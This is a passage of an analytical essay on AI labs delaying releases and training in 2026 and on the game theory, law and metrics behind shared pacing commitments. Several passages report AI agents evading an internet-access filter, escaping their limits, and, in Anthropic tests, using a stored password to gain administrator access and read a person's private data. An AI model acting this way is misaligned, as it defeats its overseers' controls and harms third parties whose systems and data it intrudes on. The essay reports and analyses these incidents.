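| February to June 2026 | Anthropic: general release of Mythos | Too dangerous for the public | About 4 months |
| August 2026 | OpenAI: some frontier training | Break-in at Hugging Face | 2 weeks, longer for the largest runs |
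| August 2026 | Anthropic: some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training | Models had reached real systems during tests | Several weeks |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: training, testing and use of its most capable models | An agent had evaded internet controls | Until new safeguards were ready |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | Open-ended when announced |
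| September 2026 | Google: general access to Gemini 4 Argon | Evaluation still under way | At least until late October |
| November 2026 | Anthropic: initial training of its next model | Security and alignment | At least 6 weeks |

The first delay was short and probably did Anthropic little commercial harm. According to Time, the company held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet after a trial suggested the model could help terrorists make biological weapons, then released it once it had resolved its concerns about the danger.

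Anthropic gave up much more by restricting Mythos, losing much of its lead by Amodei's account. Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group got access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic then found a way to sell such models more widely. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* describes the versions released in September, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, as the same model with different safeguards. Fable was on general sale, while only members of trusted-access programmes could use Mythos, for work such as cybersecurity.

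OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September despite its first pause. The scope of its second pause is less clear. According to many headlines, OpenAI had stopped training its latest models, but the company's statement, as quoted by the Press Trust of India, covered "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The pause therefore also applied to testing models and to inference, which means running them once trained. It is unclear whether "with tool-use" also limited which training had to stop. OpenAI traced the second pause to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot.

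The news about GPT-6.1 Astra came eight days later. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout after its researchers raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with access limited to selected users.

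A company that withholds a model from customers loses sales, but its researchers can still use the model to build the next one, which they couldn't do if the company had delayed training it. Anthropic reported that Claude led less than 1% of its AI research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August, a period that includes most of the delay in releasing Mythos. METR, which spent 11 weeks examining the company, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times) on well-specified tasks. It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI.

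### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic's latest delay does affect research. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei's reasons were to better protect the model's weights and improve alignment. Anthropic had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. The company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with their progress by January.

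Anthropic had already disclosed part of this in its share prospectus of 26 October. It told investors that it was delaying the pretraining of a new base model for more than a month to guard against theft of its weights and intellectual property. The run had not begun, although NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* described the delay as a pause in training. In November, Anthropic added alignment as a reason for the delay.

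Accounts of a second measure also differ. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it was better at spotting misuse, while Tech Trenches says the pause covered only some newer models. Either way, the pause did not affect the versions of Fable and Mythos that Anthropic had released on 9 November.

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led its American rivals by three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of that lead. It would use up 12% to 23% of a six- to twelve-month lead over Chinese developers. These figures assume that the release is delayed by the full six weeks, but Anthropic could make up some of the time by shortening later stages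 or using more chips.

Anthropic also adopted a rule that its researchers must wait 14 days after they finish training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work is exempt. The aim is to let people study a model before they use it to build its successor.

Anthropic's two-week wait slows its research little at present, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. It could slow research more later, if new models bring larger gains in speed. The wait would set researchers back a little over a day if the new model made them 10% faster, and a week if it doubled their speed. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own wait is between about a sixth and a quarter as long as the one it would accept under a common rule.

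Outsiders would also have trouble checking the 14 days. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research, and some work makes models both safer and more capable. For example, a method that makes training more reliable could improve both a model's alignment and its abilities.

### What rivals did next

Rivals have matched some of these measures but, as far as is publicly known, not the delays. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support when Amodei first called for slower progress in September. Sam Altman also promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Amodei's proposal, summarised in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, would give such evaluators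 much the same access as employees and have them check whether a company follows the practices it claims to. Mowshowitz reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given them quite that much access, partly to protect its intellectual property.

OpenAI and Google also restricted access to strong models in September, as Anthropic had done with Mythos. They may have followed its example, or faced the same problem once their own models became good at hacking. A restricted release is easier for competitors to match than a halt in training, because a company that restricts access still has some customers and keeps learning from them.

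OpenAI responded to the November delay the same day with a statement that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and it asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches found no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body in the statement.

According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and said that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. All four came out before Amodei's essay, and the first came out before Anthropic had told investors about its delay. Google must have been preparing them for months, so the releases are evidence that it did not slow down in those weeks, but not that it sped up to exploit Anthropic's absence.

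Chinese developers, which had launched 16 models in September, also kept releasing more. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) carried a headline on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, that Tencent had published the weights of its Hy4 Flash model.

Anthropic behaved much the same way when OpenAI held back. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause and ten days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down. By late October, after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic clearly had the best model available and expected its growth to recover. OpenAI's restraint probably helped its closest rival, even if Anthropic had chosen its release date long before.

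It is too early to know what Anthropic will lose by its own delay. A model that starts training in January instead of November will reach customers later in 2027, and until then the company can sell its existing models. To tell whether rivals exploited the delay, we would need to know whether they moved up their plans after hearing about it. A rival's quick launch could be a response, but it could also have been scheduled already.

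Customers may limit a company's restraint more directly than rivals do. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to help it detect misuse and complex cyberattacks. Many business customers objected, so Anthropic developed a replacement, which it announced in September. The new system lets businesses control how their data is stored and reviewed, and does not require Anthropic's staff to look at the data. It may catch misuse just as well.

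That dispute may have cost Anthropic more than the delay of Mythos. Its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to the data rule, the strength of GPT-6 Astra and customers' dislike of several Claude models.

### Other reasons to hold back

A company can have selfish reasons to be careful. When the critic Nathan Calvin listed Anthropic's computing deals and its abandoned pledge as signs that it was racing, Amodei answered with a list of costly choices, including delaying Mythos, filtering out dangerous biology very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He conceded that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubts that any of the choices was a scheme but thinks circumstances forced several of them.

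Incidents explain much of OpenAI's restraint. It paused in August and September, both times after its agents had escaped their limits. A company whose agents are attacking other people's computers has to stop them, whatever it thinks about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's August pause has a similar explanation. The company told investors that four of its models had reached real systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system and read a person's private data. Anthropic then suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused higher-risk training.

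The November delay had no such trigger, according to Amodei. But better security also protects Anthropic's business. A thief who copied the weights would get the results of an enormous investment for almost nothing, and a rival state with a copy could wipe out the company's lead. A developer that cared only about winning might accept a six-week delay to prevent such a theft. The work on alignment is better evidence of concern for people outside the company, although customers also want models that follow instructions.

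Anthropic also has legal and political reasons for caution. It told investors that people could sue it over harm done by its models, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. It also warned that an accident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Fear of a backlash gives a company reason to prevent its own accidents, but it can't prevent an accident at a rival by delaying its own models.

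Where these motives apply, restraint is more dependable because it doesn't rest on an executive's goodwill. They work best for harm that would quickly hurt the company too, such as a break-in that investigators can trace, and are weaker for dangers that would mostly affect outsiders or appear years later. Of the cases so far, Mythos is the best evidence that a developer will give up a commercial lead for the sake of others, although Anthropic would also have faced lawsuits and bad publicity if criminals had used the model for serious attacks.

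The stock-market listing could have given Anthropic a reason to publicize the delay or a reason to keep quiet about it. Tech Trenches argues that the company's warnings tend to coincide with product launches and fundraising, and notes that the company presented the same delay as a risk before the listing and as safety leadership afterwards. A reputation for caution might attract some investors. But a company about to sell shares has an obvious reason not to tell buyers that its next product will be late, and Anthropic still disclosed the delay more than three weeks before trading began. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties.

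Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, to close at $106.45, but this is not clear evidence that investors reward restraint, or even that they don't punish it. MSCI, which compiles stock-market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay. If their purchases alone would have raised the price by 18%, investors' response to the announcement would have been slightly negative.

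Investors could also have known about the delay for a month, so the share price may already have reflected it. The new information in the essay included Amodei's proposals for regulation, which might raise Anthropic's value if they slowed its rivals too. The shares had been trading for only 11 days, too short a time to establish how much they normally move. A better test would cover many announced delays at several companies and compare how each company's shares moved that day with how they would have been expected to move without the announcement. So far, Anthropic's is the only such delay by a developer whose share price depends mainly on its AI models.

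## Can rivals keep a shared commitment?

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The heads of several developers have since called for the industry to slow down together. Whether they could rely on one another depends largely on how soon each would find out if another broke its word, and what it could do in response.

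### When cheating pays

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a firm does better by deploying early, no matter what its rival does. But rivals who meet repeatedly have a reason to cooperate, because a firm that cheats now can lose its rival's cooperation later.

With the same payoffs as before, each firm gets 3 in a period when both hold back, 1 when both deploy early, and 5 when it alone deploys early. Each firm holds back until it learns that the other has cheated, then deploys early in every period after that. A payoff in the next period is worth δ times the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1.

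A firm that always cooperates gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). If it cheats and its rival takes L periods to find out, it gets 5 for L periods and 1 from then on, for a total of

[5(1 − δᴸ) + δᴸ]/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as long as 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᴸ, or

δᴸ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation survives if cheating stays hidden for no more than six periods, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. With a discount factor of 0.95, the limit rises to thirteen periods.

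The discount factor reflects both a firm's impatience and the chance that the race will end before future cooperation can benefit it. Suppose a firm discounts each period by 2% for impatience and sees an 18% chance that someone will win outright before the next one. Its discount factor is then 0.98 × 0.82, or about 0.8, and cooperation survives only three hidden periods. A pact is therefore most fragile when the firms think they are close to the finish, which is also when the systems are likely to be most dangerous.

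Ending cooperation for good is a drastic response to cheating, particularly if the accusation might be mistaken. A shorter punishment can work, but with a discount factor of 0.9 and cheating that stays hidden for three periods, the firms would have to stop cooperating for at least five periods to make cheating unprofitable. Even a long enough punishment does not guarantee cooperation, because if each firm expects the other to deploy early in every period, both will.

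### What rivals cannot see

A public release is hard to hide, but a company can train a model and use it internally without telling anyone. By Amodei's account, Anthropic was already holding back its Mythos model in February 2026. It revealed the model on 7 April, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. This broke no agreement, but if it had, rivals might have needed about two months to find out. If a period is a month, a shared commitment would survive two hidden periods at a discount factor of 0.9 or 0.8, but not at 0.7.

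The simple game understates the problem because it starts afresh in every period. In reality, a company that secretly trains a stronger model can use it to build the next one, so by the time its rivals respond, it may have a lead they cannot close. A pact that covers only releases would not prevent this kind of cheating.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira, 2022) models developers who choose whether to enter a binding agreement to act safely. Either the other signatories or an institution penalizes developers who sign the agreement and then break it, while those who never sign remain free to take risks. Strategies with higher payoffs spread through the population of developers.

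They compared voluntary agreements that penalize breaches with a scheme that punishes all risky development. In a short race, blanket punishment can do harm when the risk is small and society would gain more from speed. The voluntary agreements led to socially beneficial outcomes in all the short races studied. But this result depends on someone being able to detect a breach and penalize the offender, and developers' actual pledges have mostly lacked a way to do either.

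### When a rival's stop is hard to see

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance their technology at a constant speed until they choose to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits rises or stays the same as the leader advances, and disappears once both have stopped. When the risk is high enough compared with the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other stops.

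If two rival firms can each see immediately when the other stops, they will not race forever. Both stop at some point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. That point can still be very dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, which uses illustrative figures, the firms stop when the accumulated chance of disaster is about 22% if market shares do not depend on who is ahead. If shares do depend on who is ahead, both firms can continue until the chance is about 78%.

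Fudenberg and Koh then assume that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. If the average delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain. Neither firm gains by stopping alone, because it would fall behind while its rival, unaware of the stop, kept racing and the danger continued. With a shorter delay, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, so the technology can overshoot the safe-information stopping point by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

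The outcome also depends on trust, because each firm may suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If trust is low, the firms always race to ruin. If it is intermediate, they may either stop at once or race to ruin, depending on what each expects. If it is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can make firms less likely to stop. A firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait instead of stopping first, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes attractive again only when detection is faster still. This is a reason to combine monitoring with an agreed date on which everyone stops.

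### How long progress can stay hidden

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can slow down and speed up again, which is closer to what developers now propose. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than a firm can develop AI at full speed. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster. They can race, or they can pace by keeping capability level with safety.

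A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed. For a constant disaster rate λ while capability is ahead of safety, the firms' behaviour depends on two thresholds:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting cooperation on pace is not.
- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
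- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

The first threshold is the extra growth in profit that both firms would get by racing together. The second is larger because a firm that slows down alone also falls behind its rival. Between the two thresholds, both firms would be better off if they both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Faster safety progress lowers both thresholds, which makes pacing easier.

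The model then adds a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which rivals cannot see it. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead before its rival can react. With a constant disaster rate, the condition for pacing has the same form as in the repeated game:

e^(−kL) ≥ (C − P)/(C − R).

Here L is the lag, and k is the rate at which the cheater discounts future profits, after allowing for growth and the risk of disaster. C is the value of racing against a rival that never notices, P the value of pacing, and R the value of a race between both firms. C, P and R correspond to 5, 3 and 1.

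The table uses values from one of the paper's examples, with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, but assumes a constant disaster rate. One unit of time is how long a firm at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability.

| Disaster rate when capability is ahead of safety | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

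An agreement between rivals can survive more secrecy when racing is more dangerous, because a developer that cheats also puts its own profits at risk. When the danger is modest, even a short delay in detecting cheating can undo the agreement. In practice, this depends on how dangerous the developers believe racing to be. If two developers had identical monitoring and profits, the one whose leaders thought the risk was small would still be the one to break the agreement.

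Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, like those Amodei has proposed, could shorten the lag. However, their model has only two firms, and in it safety progresses at the same rate whatever the firms do. If pacing also freed researchers to work on safety, it would be easier to sustain than the model implies.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Developers had made joint promises before anyone proposed to limit their speed. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. The commitments included having outside experts test models before release and protecting unreleased model weights.

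The best study of whether companies complied is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored all sixteen companies that made the commitments on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means that outsiders, including rivals, had no public evidence that the company had kept its promise. It does not prove a breach, because a company may protect its weights well without disclosing it.

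In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. As written, this was stronger than anything six companies signed in Washington two years later. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had met them. Only thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025, so at least three of the original signatories were eight months late.

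Companies faced few consequences for breaking the commitments they made in Seoul. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of doing so by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety testing. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and nobody had the power under the agreement to decide who was right.

### What developers offered in 2026

The 2026 proposals are more ambitious. They differ in what they would require, whom they would cover, who would check compliance and what a company would lose by breaking them.

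| Proposal | Content | Companies covered | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | International effort to control the pace of AI | None; employees signed it | Nobody | None |
| Evaluator pledges, September | Outside evaluators with access close to that of employees | Anthropic and OpenAI | The evaluators | Bad publicity |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | Six signatories | Each company's own team and auditor | No legal penalty |
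| Pachocki's limits, 22 November | No crossing a capability limit before a monitoring milestone | None yet | Undecided | Undecided |
| Altman and Brockman's essay, 30 November | Limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence | None yet | Undecided | Undecided |
| Amodei's essay, 30 November | Five rules for federal law | The most capable developers, if enacted | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Regulators could block training or deployment |

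In the letter, 1,386 employees of frontier companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI. They acknowledged that no developer could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The letter does not restrict any company, but it may have increased trust a little by showing developers that many of their rivals' staff would also welcome a slowdown.

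The evaluator pledges directly address the problem of hidden progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that capabilities should advance slowly enough for work on the risks to keep up. He offered evaluators desks, badges and company laptops, along with "permissions mostly comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have", according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. The evaluators can report incidents, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised to slow down. If the companies agreed to limit their pace, evaluators would help sustain that limit, especially if they could tell rivals about a breach without revealing trade secrets.

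Other executives have suggested different checks. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Musk wants developers to give competitors early access to their models to check for security risks. A rival has a strong incentive to find faults, but also to exaggerate them or copy what it sees. Hassabis prefers an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models before release. That would help with releases, but a developer could still train a model and use it internally before the body saw it.

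The White House Accord has the most signatories of the 2026 agreements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Gan's analysis suggests that its audits could improve safety work without making anyone slow down. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman wants to use OpenAI's proposed measure of progress to build on the companies' promise in the accord to establish safety standards.

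Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further on 30 November. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with developers adding safeguards before their systems cross each threshold. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that they also want common standards so that companies that spend longer on testing do not lose out to faster competitors. OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

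Some of these statements commit the speaker to less than they seem to. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Anthropic told investors Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". A listed company has good legal reasons to add such a sentence, because investors can sue over misleading forecasts. The sentence also gives rivals reason not to treat the call as a promise.

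### A limit based on perplexity

To agree on a pace, developers need a way to measure it. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. One possible milestone for better monitoring is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

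A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its log-perplexity is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n.

Suppose a model gave the three tokens in a text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The log-perplexity is (0.105 + 0.693 + 1.609)/3, or about 0.80. The perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.2, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

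OpenAI published its models' scores on a sample of its own computer code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, models began to solve open mathematics problems, and OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). If these scores use natural logarithms, as is standard, the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at a score of 0.76.

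Perplexity suits a pact because developers can measure it during pretraining, long before a model reaches customers. An evaluator could therefore warn rivals that a company was approaching the limit while there was still time to stop. OpenAI published the scores despite admitting that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", which makes the gesture more credible than a general call for restraint.

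Comparing companies is harder because developers train on different data and split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well overall, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. If the first averages an uncertainty of 0.8 per token, the second averages 1.0, because it spreads the same total uncertainty (250 × 0.8 = 200 × 1.0) over fewer tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested measuring uncertainty per byte of text instead, which would remove this difference.

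Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's because it had access to OpenAI's test data and used the same tokeniser. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Other developers do not have that access, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no comparable figures from them. Anthropic, newly listed, was in a legally sensitive period until 14 December, which may have discouraged it from publishing any.

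### How a company could game the limit

A developer could stay within a perplexity limit and still build a far more capable system. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, then train the model to reason, use tools and work for longer. OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity.

Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although almost three years separated them. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period. He concludes that perplexity is useful but misses at least half the picture.

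Under this limit, companies would want a worse test score, whereas they usually game tests to make their models look better. Training on the test text, the usual way to cheat, would bring a company closer to the limit. A developer could instead leave out training data that resembles the test, so that its model predicted the test text badly but remained strong elsewhere. It could also report the score of an early version, or stop pretraining just short of the limit and use the saved computing power for later stages of training.

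An outside evaluator could make these tricks harder by choosing fresh test texts from several fields, measuring every large training run and testing the finished system's capabilities. The capability tests matter most because they would catch gains that perplexity misses. But they come later and become outdated quickly, which is why Pachocki wanted a different measure. A limit based on both perplexity and capability tests would be harder to cheat, but it would also be harder to agree on.

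OpenAI's proposal for industry limits on AI does not yet have a numerical threshold, start date or agreed milestone. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that nobody has decided who would verify compliance. OpenAI has offered a metric, but a company would still have to say at what value it would stop.

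### Competition law

An agreement to slow down could also be illegal. Competition law forbids many agreements between rivals to restrict output or hold back new products, because they usually harm customers. A good motive is not always a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), American engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it would not accept that competition itself was unreasonable.

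European law specifically covers agreements that limit technical development. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal standard. Unlike the carmakers' technology, which would have protected the public, the technology that AI developers agreed to hold back might endanger it. European law can exempt an agreement whose benefits reach consumers, but the developers would have to prove that theirs qualified.

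The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to. Common testing methods or incident reports are much easier to defend than a joint decision to delay the next generation of products. In the United States, companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. They also have broad protection when they lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. That may partly explain why executives have been more willing to ask governments for common limits than to sign such limits among themselves. The threat of prosecution is real, but it is also a convenient excuse, since a developer that wanted a pact could publish a draft and ask the authorities for their view.

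### Companies outside the agreement

A pact among American developers would leave out companies that could overtake them. In the simple game, a developer gains nothing by holding back against a rival that always deploys early, so one company outside the pact can lead the others to abandon it. An outside company matters less if it is far behind, since the signatories can then use part of their lead to work on safety without losing first place.

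Chinese developers are the main difficulty. One of them, Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul commitments, which shows that such companies will join at least a weak agreement. But Chinese companies did not sign the White House Accord, and several publish their models' weights, which they cannot recall under any later agreement.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models restraint between two countries, one of which starts six months behind with less computing power. Each needs enough time to respond if the other makes a secret advance. In the main example, cooperation can last until month 18.9. The more alike the countries are, the less time each has to respond, so they need closer monitoring and their agreement ends sooner. If their computing power is closer, cooperation may not be possible at all.

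This gives some support to Amodei's view that a lead over China makes caution possible. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants the United States to stop exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to end remote access to data centres from there. However, these controls might make China less willing to sign an agreement or allow inspections of its data centres. The case for them is therefore stronger if a deal with Beijing seems unlikely.

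### Replacing promises with law

Amodei welcomes the White House Accord but argues that even one company can put the public at risk by backing out of its voluntary commitments. He therefore wants Congress to require companies to assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, submit to independent tests, and allow evaluators to work inside the company. He also proposes a waiting period before a stronger model can help build its successor, and a link between the pace of development and progress on safety. Regulators could stop training or deployment if capabilities passed a threshold without matching safeguards.

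A legal penalty changes the prisoner's dilemma more reliably than a promise does. Suppose a firm that deploys early has a probability q of paying a fine F. Against a rival that holds back, its expected payoff from deploying early falls from 5 to 5 − qF. Holding back is then better if qF is above 2, which is also enough if the rival deploys early. If regulators catch half of all breaches, the fine has to exceed 4, and if they catch a tenth, it has to exceed 20. The firms do not need to trust each other or care about the distant future. But the law still needs good monitoring, and a fine does little to deter a firm that expects to win an enormous prize, so the power to stop a training run matters too.

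Critics who want legislation disagree about how much Amodei should influence it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and objects to letting the industry police itself. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed permanently banning superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) also reports that some safety experts think Amodei's rules would not stop the most dangerous advances. Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

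There are reasonable objections to relying on law. Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and help China catch up, and an American statute would not bind Chinese developers at home. Others fear that costly rules would protect the largest companies. Congress might also choose a poor measure and take years to change it, while developers learned to build around it. In the model by Han and colleagues, penalizing all risky development can also do harm where the risk is small.

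Amodei's plan partly addresses this by applying only to the most capable developers. Congress could also legally require developers to obey a limit and let a technical agency revise it. The penalty would stay stable as the limit changed, but the agency would have a great deal of power and developers would have a strong reason to lobby it.

Voluntary agreements can still be useful before a law exists. Companies can use them to test whether evaluators get the access they need and whether a waiting period works, as Anthropic is doing with its 14-day rule. A public promise may also gain some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. This works best for specific promises, since vague ones are hard to break.

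Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the prospects for new rules. Trump could still veto them, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override him.

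## How rivalry between firms differs from pressure inside one institution

Without a law, nobody can order every AI developer to stop at once. A chief executive can order every team in a company to stop, but companies and government agencies have still gone ahead with systems that their own staff thought unsafe. Rivalry between firms and pressure inside one institution can both lead to that decision, but for different reasons, so a remedy for one may do little about the other.

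### Five differences

| | Rival firms | Teams in one institution |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order everyone to stop | Nobody, unless a government does | The head of the institution |
| Who sees the safety information | Each firm sees its own and guesses at the rest | The head can ask for all of it, but may not hear what staff know |
| Whether losers can get compensation | Only if rivals sign a contract | The head can move money, staff and computing power |
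| What happens to those who slow down | They lose customers, investors and researchers to rivals | They lose budgets or promotions if the head rewards speed |
| Who answers for a disaster | Each firm for its own product, and nobody for the race | The head in principle, though many people had a part in the decision |

Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma are teams in one company, with the same payoffs as before. The company gets 3 + 3 = 6 if both teams hold back, 5 + 0 = 5 if one deploys early, and 1 + 1 = 2 if both do. A chief executive who wants the highest total tells both to hold back.

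Suppose her board also gives her a bonus of b for each early deployment. She then gets 6 if both teams hold back, 5 + b if one deploys early and 2 + 2b if both do. If b is below 1, she still holds both back. If b is between 1 and 3, she lets one team deploy early, and if it is above 3, she tells both to, although that is the worst result for the company. Her authority prevents the dilemma only if her own rewards depend on the joint result.

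She can also change what the teams want. Suppose a team that deploys early while the other waits must give the other team 2.5 of its 5. It keeps 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by waiting too. The team that waits gets 2.5 instead of 0, more than the 1 it would get by also deploying early. Both teams then prefer to wait, so the company never has to move the money. Rival firms could sign a contract with the same terms, but they would need someone to judge what counts as early, and competition law might forbid it.

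### The Boeing 737 MAX

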